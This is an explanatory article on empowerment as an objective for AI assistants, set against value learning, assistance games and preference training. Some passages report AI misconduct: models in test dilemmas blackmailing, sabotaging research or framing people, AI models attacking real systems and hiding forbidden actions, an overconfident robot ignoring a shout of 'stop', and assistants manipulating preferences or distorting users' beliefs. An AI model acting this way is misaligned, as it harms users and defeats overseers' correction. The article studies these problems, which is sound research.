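# Empowerment as an objective for AI agents: helping people by increasing what they can do

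## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations or the later state of its surroundings, expressed in bits. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a bacterium, a person or a robot. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, then at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for artificial creatures. In a later line of research, an AI assistant estimates the empowerment of the person it serves and acts to increase that, rather than its own.

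That later use addresses a practical problem, which is that an assistant has to help someone whose goal it does not know. For example, a robot may see someone set off across a cluttered room without knowing whether they want to reach the window, the desk or the door. The usual approach is to infer the goal from the person's behaviour and then help with it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that this gets difficult when there are many possible goals or nobody can list them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that people act against their stated goals, do not know their goals or change their minds, and that an assistant working from a slightly wrong guess can do real damage. Both papers propose helping without inferring the goal. The robot could clear the boxes off the floor, which would make it easier to reach the window, the desk or the door.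 Turning this into an objective for a machine requires a number for how much a person can do from their current position.

### States, actions and bits

Most of this research describes the world as a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each moment the world is in a *state*, a full description of the situation. The agent picks an *action*, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number that scores states or steps, and an ordinary reinforcement learner looks for the policy that collects the most reward. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a plan or a measure covers. Empowerment uses all of these except the reward.

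The rest of the machinery is Claude Shannon's, from 1948. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die 2.58 bits, and a foregone conclusion 0. *Mutual information* is the amount by which the uncertainty about one quantity shrinks, on average, for someone who learns another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

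*Channel capacity* concerns a sender who picks X and a receiver who sees Y. The channel fixes how likely each Y is for each X, but the sender may choose how often to send each X. Capacity is the mutual information under the best such choice:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Mutual information therefore depends on what the sender happens to do, whereas capacity is a property of the channel alone.

### The 2005 definition

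In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated an agent's body and surroundings as such a channel. The agent sends a sequence of n actions into the world. The world does whatever it does with them, and n steps later the agent's sensor receives a reading. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions that begins at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading just after the last action, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the possible sequences. Empowerment is zero for an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading, and one bit for an agent that can reliably put the world into either of two states and tell them apart.

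Designers of adaptive systems normally write a utility function, a score for situations, by hand for each new creature and task. Klyubin and colleagues, who were not concerned with assistance, wanted one that was *universal*, meaning the same formula would apply to any body in any environment, and *local*, meaning an agent could work it out from its near future without knowing the whole world. They noticed that many specific utilities, such as money in the bank, status in a troop of chimpanzees and the number of legal moves in the board game Othello, seem to measure how many things one could do if one wanted to. Their slogan for the resulting advice was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

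### A worked example

In a simple example, an agent on a square grid can stay put or step north, east, south or west, and a sensor reports its position. If it steps into a wall, it stays where it was. Nothing in this example is random. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, a tutorial on the measure, that without randomness the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

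| Situation | Steps | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked cell | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead end with one exit | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Open grid | 1 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Open grid | 2 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Open grid | 5 | 61 | 5.93 |

On the open grid, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps. Empowerment is the logarithm of this number, so each extra bit means twice as many outcomes. Opening a locked cell onto one neighbouring square therefore adds one bit, as does increasing the number of places someone can reach from 1,000 to 2,000.

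The two-step case also shows what the maximum in the formula does. There are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 cells to end up in. Five of the sequences lead back to the start, and only one leads to the cell two steps due north. An agent that picked sequences at random would land on some cells more often than others, and its actions would carry 3.54 bits of information about its final position. If it favored the sequences that lead to rarer cells, so that every cell became equally likely, the figure would rise to its maximum of 3.70 bits, which is the capacity.

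Noise lowers empowerment even when the number of possible outcomes stays the same. Suppose a two-way switch should turn a lamp on or off but does the opposite 10% of the time. If the switch always worked, its two outcomes would give one bit of empowerment. With the errors, someone who knows which way the switch was set still has H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. At a failure rate of 50% it is zero, because the lamp's state no longer depends on the switch.

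### What the simulated agents did

In the first 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for each cell of a grid and mapped the results, without having the agents act. They put a box on the open grid and measured five-step empowerment around it. When the agent could not move the box, values near it fell slightly, to as low as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some paths. When the agent could both push and see the box, values rose towards it, up to 7.79 bits, because the agent could reach each final position with the box in several different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box.

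They also mapped a 10-by-10 maze. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and ten-step empowerment from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to every other cell. This is a pleasing result because empowerment is a local measure, while average distance depends on the whole maze. But it comes from only one maze, and Salge and colleagues report in their tutorial that nobody had worked out in general when such a correspondence holds. It fails whenever something important lies just beyond the number of steps considered.

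The same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, used the measure as the fitness score in simulated evolution. A source at the centre of a grid gave off a signal that weakened with distance, and the agent's sensor reported which of up to 20 sampling points around it picked up the strongest signal. Evolution arranged the points to maximise four-step empowerment, without anyone specifying a design. For an agent living at the source, the best sensors gave 4.32 bits of empowerment, the most that a sensor with 20 readings can carry, and roughly tracked the agent's displacement from the centre. For an agent living 20 cells from the source along both axes, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits and reported only the bearing to the source.

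*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes an agent that acts on its own empowerment. The system was a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top, a standard exercise in control theory. The controller could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. At every step, it computed the ten-step empowerment of the two states its pushes would lead to and chose the push that led to the higher value. This kept the pole up, although the program contained no instruction to balance it. An upright pole can still go either way, but past a certain angle it falls whatever the cart does, and empowerment drops to zero. Human judgement entered when the researchers chose the pole's final angle as the reading used to calculate empowerment. A different choice would have produced different empowerment values.

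In the pole experiment, the controller uses the distribution of action sequences that achieves the capacity only to score states. It decides where to go based on those scores and never draws its actions from the distribution.

### What counts as an outcome

The map is flat around the invisible box because the definition ends the channel at the agent's sensor. The Hertfordshire group chose this deliberately. They observe that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive the result, you will never know you have that control, so they do not count it. Oddly, this means that a mirror and an echo both score well, because every posture gives a different image and every word shouted into a canyon comes back, even though nothing else in the world has changed. The group's second 2005 paper describes a creature in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its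 own eyes. Selection for empowerment preserves both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they are useful. In the limit, an agent whose sensor records its own past actions can distinguish every sequence of actions from every other. Salge and colleagues note that all states then get the same maximal score, so the measure no longer ranks them.

The alternative is to end the channel at the state of the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, distinguish the two targets and explain that early work often treated them as the same by assuming that the agent sees everything. With the state as target, the mirror adds nothing. But a full state description includes much that nobody cares about, so in practice designers select part of it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes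 this choice in the formula as a matrix that selects which components of the future state count. In a Minecraft-like game, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, counted only the contents of the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over one's health would include the ability to make it worse. The inventors of empowerment wanted a measure free of hand-made judgements, but choosing the variables introduces one, and for an assistant that choice determines what counts as help.

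The horizon matters in a similar way. With a horizon of one step, someone in the middle of a tiny locked room scores the same as someone in an open field, provided the walls are a step away. With a horizon of 100 steps in a 10-by-10 maze, an agent can reach every cell from any other, so empowerment is again the same everywhere. An agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another, a problem Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

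### Plans made blind and plans that react

The 2005 definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent fixes all n actions in advance and carries them out regardless of what it observes. In a *closed-loop* version, later actions may depend on what the agent has seen so far. The two versions can give very different values. Suppose a lamp comes on red or green with equal probability, and a moment later a person may switch its colour or leave it alone. A person who must decide before the lamp comes on has no influence over the final colour, because red and green are equally likely whichever they choose. If they can look first, they can follow the rule "end on green" or the rule "end on red" and succeed every time, which gives them one bit of empowerment.

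Researchers have formalised this in more than one way. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, trace one version to Philippe Capdepuy, who replaced mutual information with *directed information*:

I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already provided. The sum excludes information flowing from observations to actions, which ordinary mutual information would also count. Ji and colleagues instead treat the sender's message as a choice among whole reactive policies, which they call skills, so a state is empowering if many distinguishable skills work from there.

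*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses directed information with the entire path of states as the outcome. The resulting value is never below the open-loop figure for the endpoint, and never above T·log₂|A|, where T is the number of steps and |A| the number of available actions. On the open grid, two steps lead to 13 endpoints but trace 25 different paths, so counting paths raises the value from 3.70 bits to 4.64. Because of such differences in definition, empowerment figures from different papers are seldom comparable.

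In 2013 Salge and colleagues guessed that including feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. They may be right about mazes, but the assumption is less plausible for a person with a robot beside them, since people watch what the robot does and adjust.

### What a person could do and what they do

Capacity is about potential, and much of the work on assistance uses something else. *Effective empowerment* keeps the mutual information and drops the maximum. It is the information that a person's actions do carry about the future, given how they and everyone around them actually behave. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds this up over time:

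E(πₕ, πᵣ) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here πₕ and πᵣ are the policies of the human and the robot, aₜ is the human's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. The discount factor γ, a number below one, gives later terms less weight. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with a fixed horizon of H steps and shortens "effective empowerment" to "empowerment" throughout. Ji and colleagues call the capacity "potential empowerment" to distinguish it from effective empowerment.

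Effective empowerment drops the maximum so that it can be calculated from only a record of what people did and what happened next. Calculating capacity requires knowing the results of behaviour that nobody has tried.

A drawback of effective empowerment is that it depends on a person's habits. Someone on the open grid who always walks north has an effective empowerment of zero at every cell, however free they are to move, because their action is fully predictable and so carries no information. If they toss a coin between going north and staying put, they have one bit. If they choose at random among all five moves, they have 2.32 bits, the full capacity. By this measure, someone who wanders aimlessly scores higher than someone who knows where they are going. This objection is weaker, though it still applies, when an assistant sees a person pursue many goals over time, because the person will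 then do different things in the same spot on different days, and that variation raises the score. Yang and colleagues illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and hold that the one with the key scores higher even if they choose never to leave. That is true of capacity, but under their paper's formula for effective empowerment, a key that its owner never uses adds nothing to the score.

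### Computing the number

For small problems there is an exact method, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It needs a table that gives, for each action sequence, the probability of each outcome. The *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm* then runs as follows:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, compute how far its outcomes differ from the average outcome over all sequences. The measure of difference is the sum, over outcomes s, of p(s|a) · log₂[p(s|a) / p(s)].
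3. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 raised to that number, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Repeat until the average of the differences stops changing. That average is the capacity.

The algorithm shifts weight from redundant sequences to those with distinctive results. For example, a switch might always turn a lamp off when set to "off" but fail to turn it on 10% of the time when set to "on". The algorithm starts with each setting at 50% and estimates the capacity at 0.758 bits. Because "off" is the more reliable signal, the first round lowers the weight on "on" to 46.4%. That weight settles near 45.6%, with a capacity of 0.763 bits.

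The table makes large problems intractable. Five actions give 5ⁿ sequences of length n: about 3,000 for five steps, nearly 10 million for ten, and 95 trillion for twenty. The pole experiment had two actions and ten steps, which gave 1,024 sequences, and the researchers ran each one from 625 slightly different starting positions to get the probabilities for a single state. To move toward states with higher empowerment, an agent needs the value at every state it might visit. Ji and colleagues say exact methods fail in high-dimensional settings because they must search for the best behaviour at one state and then repeat the search for all the others. Researchers now use estimates from neural networks in these settings.

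In worlds without randomness, empowerment can be estimated with less computation. Salge and colleagues, in the 2014 paper, try a random sample of action sequences and count the different places they lead to. This works well when random behaviour is about equally likely to reach each outcome, but it can miss many outcomes when some are much harder to reach. If there are ten possible outcomes, random behaviour might lead to one of them 91% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time. By their formula for the expected count, 100 samples would then find fewer than seven of the ten on average. Sampling never overcounts, and it tends to miss the options that take a particular, deliberate sequence of actions to reach, which for people are often the valuable ones.

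### From self to other

So far, we have considered an agent's empowerment over its own options. An AI that maximised its own empowerment would gather options for itself. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals seek similar means, already gives reason to fear this from capable systems. The proposal for assistants uses the same formula, but with the actions of the person being helped instead of the AI's.

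Two agents now act at once, a human h and a robot r, and the next state depends on both. To get a channel for the human alone, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over what the robot will do:

p(s′ | s, aₕ) = Σ πᵣ(aᵣ | s) · P(s′ | s, aₕ, aᵣ), summed over the robot's actions aᵣ

The robot's policy πᵣ has become part of the human's surroundings, like walls and doors. *Human empowerment* is the capacity of this channel. Because the human's options depend on πᵣ, the robot can look for the policy that maximizes the human's empowerment, summed over the states they will pass through. The sum over time matters because the robot may need several steps to fetch a key before the human's options grow.

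When a robot controls the door of the locked cell, the empowerment of the person inside depends on how the robot behaves. If it keeps the door shut, the person's one-step empowerment is zero. If it reliably holds the door open, they can stay or leave, which is one bit. Over two steps they can reach five places, which is 2.32 bits. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to open the door, the one-step value is only 0.32 bits, because an attempt to leave succeeds only half the time and the person has less control over where they end up. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to be predictable as well as useful.

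The calculation has no term for what the person wants. The robot needs a model of how the person's actions change the world, but not of their goals. This is the appeal of the approach, but it also means that a person's empowerment doesn't depend on whether they get what they want. Suppose the robot picks the person up and carries them to the desk, whatever they do. All of their actions then lead to the same place, so their empowerment over that stretch is zero, even if they were already going to the desk.

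## The alternative: learning what people value

An assistant that knew someone wanted to reach the desk would count carrying them there as a success, regardless of the effect on their empowerment. *Value learning* methods aim to provide this knowledge by building a model of what people want, based on their behaviour, their ratings or a written description. The AI system then acts on that model. *Goal inference* is the single-task version, in which the system guesses what one person is currently trying to do. The case for empowerment depends partly on how well value learning works.

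### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm observes someone's actions, assumes that those actions serve the person's goals well, and works out what they could be trying to maximise. If someone walks past the kettle to the coffee machine every morning, they probably prefer coffee to tea.

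More than one reward always fits. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which does no harm because the person's preferences stay in the same order. But a reward of zero everywhere also fits, since any behaviour is optimal when nothing matters. Some early algorithms therefore chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Later ones dropped the assumption of perfect choice and gave each action a probability that rises with its value:

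P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here θ labels a candidate reward, and Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s. β sets how reliably they pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random. At β = 1, they are about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action worth one unit more than another. Someone who follows this rule is "noisily rational", meaning they make large mistakes less often than small ones.

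*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward in this way and then adopt it. First, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee should fetch it for them, not want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward. Second, the method treats the person as if they were acting alone. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, because the learner never sees where the spare supplies are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat.

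### A game with one shared reward

Their alternative is now usually called an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot, and one reward function, R(s, aₕ, aᵣ; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a fixed parameter θ that encodes what the person cares about. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ.
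2. Both players see the current state and choose their actions.
3. The world moves to a new state, and the same reward counts for both of them.
4. The robot updates its probabilities for θ in the light of what the human did, and play returns to step 2.

The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Teaching and learning both raise this total, although neither is an explicit part of the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can still achieve the highest expected total if they base their choices only on the current state and the robot's *belief*, its probability distribution over θ. This turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see everything, which is much easier than the general problem for two agents but still hard.

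An example from the paper shows why the human should teach the robot. A person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. The robot could then infer only that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and would make 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to a person with θ = 0.52, while 50 of each would be worth 50. This person does better to make one of each. Their own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot can infer that they have no strong preference and makes 50 of each. The same is true for anyone with θ between about 0.45 and 0.55.

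### Why an unsure assistant asks

The robot's side of the game works by Bayes' rule. Suppose it considers two goals for a person in a cluttered room, the desk and the window, and starts with 50% on each. Someone heading for the desk steps left 80% of the time, and someone heading for the window steps left 20% of the time. The robot sees a step to the left:

P(desk | left) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

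Each further step to the left multiplies the odds by four.

The robot could now push the boxes away from the desk, which would block the window. Suppose this is worth 10 if the person wants the desk and −30 if they want the window. Waiting is worth 0. Asking is worth 9, because the robot then clears the right path, which is worth 10, minus 1 for the interruption.

| Steps left so far | Probability of desk | Value of clearing the desk now | Value of asking first |
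| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | −10.0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9.4 | 9 |

The robot does better to ask until it is 97.5% sure. If it couldn't ask, it would wait until it was 75% sure. The program contains no rule about asking or waiting. Both behaviors arise because the robot loses exactly as much from a wrong guess as the person does.

The same arithmetic can make the robot accept correction. Suppose it has seen three steps and is starting on the boxes when the person shouts "stop". Someone who wants the window would shout 90% of the time, while someone who wants the desk might shout 5% of the time, perhaps because of the noise. The probability of the desk falls from 98% to 78%, carrying on is now worth only 1.2, and the robot stops to ask. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, has argued that assistance games could be the core of a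 solution to controlling AI systems much more capable than people. But this depends on the machine staying unsure. If the robot had been 99.9% sure of the desk, the shout would have lowered that only to 98.2%, and it would have kept pushing the boxes.

### A test with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

A table is enough to work out a plan when there are two possible goals, but planning under uncertainty becomes intractable as the number of goals grows. Most earlier experiments used small grids and about ten possible goals. Theorists are still working on the general problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to both learn near-optimal policies over repeated rounds.

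*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports probably the largest practical test so far, run in a simplified version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Each cell in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid holds one of ten block types (counting air), so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each one wrongly placed or removed. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging out the foundations, while knowing little about the blueprint, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

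A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this might give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to compare possible actions.

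Training also required a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared several models of their behaviour. The models that assumed near-rational choice predicted real actions badly and built houses much faster than people do, and the assistants trained with them did worst. They chose a model that imitates the recorded players and adds some planning. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained much as companies train language models. One had learned to predict a builder's next action, and the second had also learned to imitate a human expert assistant. Sixteen people later played with this second assistant, AssistanceZero and a human expert, without knowing which was which, and rated the helpfulness of each out of five.

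| Assistant | House completed, simulated human | Simulated human's building actions | Share built by assistant | Rating by real people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would remove the others like them.

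The comparison slightly favors AssistanceZero because the imitator had only about nine sessions of expert help to learn from. The team also left out full training on human ratings, which is hard to apply to single moves in a building game. A more important limit for the comparison with empowerment is that every player had a blueprint. Players knew exactly what they wanted to build, their goal never changed, and it came from the same collection of houses as the training goals. The experiment shows that an assistant can plan well with an enormous number of possible goals, but it doesn't test what happens when people are unsure of their own.

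### How deployed models acquire values

Companies do not train today's chatbots by solving assistance games. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline the usual process. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text. People then compare pairs of its responses, and developers train a second network, the *preference model*, to predict their choices. In its standard form, the preference model gives each response a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B is:

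P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. This is value learning from ratings, and it mostly learns what raters in general approve of rather than what one particular user wants.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the process does little to train a model to stay unsure about its user's goal. Each response is scored by itself, so a clarifying question gets no credit for a benefit that comes two messages later. Ratings can also reward a response that only looks helpful.

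Developers now combine ratings with written principles. Anthropic, for example, has written a constitution that describes how its model Claude should behave and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how best to train a model on such principles. Its main test put models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue an assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

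The obvious remedy was to train it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well, but 30 million tokens (word fragments) of these examples reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens to about 1%. The researchers then got the same result with just 3 million tokens of examples in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the AI gives careful advice based on the constitution. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

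In a separate experiment, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents also persisted after later reinforcement learning.

It is less certain how well such training generalizes. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues found that the advice examples carried over better, though they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized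 models. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, since alignment training may often generalize poorly even if a few methods work well. But the later account concerns stronger models, and it came after incidents in which Claude and other AI models had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions.

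The principles in a constitution come from the developer, so even a model whose training generalized perfectly could follow all of them and still misread what a user is trying to do.

### Behaviour fits too many values

To learn values from what people do, a system has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

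Suppose someone always walks to the desk. The ordinary explanation is that they want to be there and know the way. Armstrong and Mindermann list three others that work for any behaviour at all:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person's only desire is to take exactly the actions they take, and they choose perfectly.
- The person hates taking exactly those actions, and always makes the worst possible choice.

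More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy the assistant adopts could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. All three odd explanations do well by this standard because each adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation has to contain much more. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for chocolate, and the explanation must class this as an error and give its size. Another problem is that reversing both the person's values and the way they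 plan in any sensible explanation gives a program of about the same length that produces the same behaviour. An assistant that accepted the reversed version would always work against the person.

The weak point of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is far from the simplest, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture with informal support. If brains do contain something like goals and plans, the sensible explanation might be long and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour. A similar argument would seem to show that physicists cannot separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe, because "everything simply happened as it did" fits the data too. One reply is that a physicist who only wants predictions can use either division, whereas an assistant needs the right one because it has to serve a person's values and compensate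 for their mistakes. The reversed explanation is also harder to dismiss than the other three, because it is built from the sensible one and is nearly as short.

Their own remedy is to add *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree about them, so they must share some of these assumptions. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. It rules out the reversed explanation, but it goes wrong when people repeat the same mistake, because the algorithm treats the repetition as evidence of a preference. In the Minecraft experiment, the researchers already knew each player's goal because they had supplied the blueprint, so they could learn directly how people fall short of it. This works well where someone can provide the goals for a sample of behaviour, but many of the things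 people want from an assistant aren't specified in advance.

Empowerment avoids the problem because it doesn't require working out which behaviour reflects a person's values and which is a mistake. Heitzig and Potham's measure of how many goals a person could attain, discussed later, also doesn't require guessing which goal the person has, but it does require a model of how they act.

### Goals left off the list, and goals that move

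Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals on the robot's list, so the robot can become confident in a wrong goal when the right one is missing. Suppose the person in the cluttered room wants the door, which is just past the desk, so they step left as often as someone heading for the desk. A robot that considers only the desk and the window will be 98% sure of the desk after three steps, and it will start on the boxes without asking. If the door had also been on its list, with a third of the starting probability, the same three steps would have led it to give the desk and the door just under 50% each, and it would have asked.

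Armstrong and Mindermann also warn of this danger, citing earlier work in which a wrong model of human reward led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. Du and colleagues report that goal inference failed in their test of shared control too. A natural remedy is to give the robot a longer list of candidate goals, and AssistanceZero shows that the list can be very long. A robot can also watch for behaviour that none of its candidate goals explains well. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) mentions robots that lose confidence in their understanding of a situation after certain human actions and then choose not to act. But this kind of check would not have helped the person heading for the door, because their steps were exactly what the robot would expect from someone walking to the desk.

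Standard assistance games also hold θ fixed for the whole game, while real preferences change. If preferences changed by themselves, the assistant could keep updating its estimate, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* already allows a different θ in each round. An assistant that can influence preferences is a harder problem. In the office-supplies example, someone who values paperclips and staples equally gets at most 50 from the robot's work. If the robot could persuade them to care only about paperclips, and were scored by their new preference, it would earn 90. Scoring it by the original preference would remove this incentive, but the robot would then also ignore people who had changed their minds for good reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest recognising manipulation by checking whether the system pushes people into situations where they act badly by their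 own standards, but this requires already knowing those standards.

When a robot serves several people with different preferences, it is also unclear whose values it should learn, and each person may gain by exaggerating their preferences. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a case where people demonstrate their preferences by making real choices, so misleading the robot means giving something up. They explore how far this loss discourages exaggeration.

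### When ratings reward the wrong thing

Ratings seem to avoid some of these difficulties because people can report what they like, but what someone likes at the end of a conversation may differ from what they would endorse later. Sharma and colleagues looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call someone *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. This differs from having less empowerment in bits. A person who asks a chatbot to write a message to their partner could still have written it themselves, so their options are intact, but they may be situationally disempowered if the message does not express what they feel.

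Researchers can rarely tell what someone's values are from a transcript, so the team mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, such as a chatbot confirming that the user was the target of a conspiracy. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the most common problem would occur in about 76,000 of them.

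The problems were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and in some cases had acted on it. In 0.018%, the user had followed the chatbot's advice to do something that did not fit their values, and some said so, with remarks like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

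To measure user approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than the average, for all three kinds of problem. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, presumably because many of them had noticed. Low ratings were therefore some sign of the harms that users recognised, but not of false beliefs, which users mostly didn't recognise.

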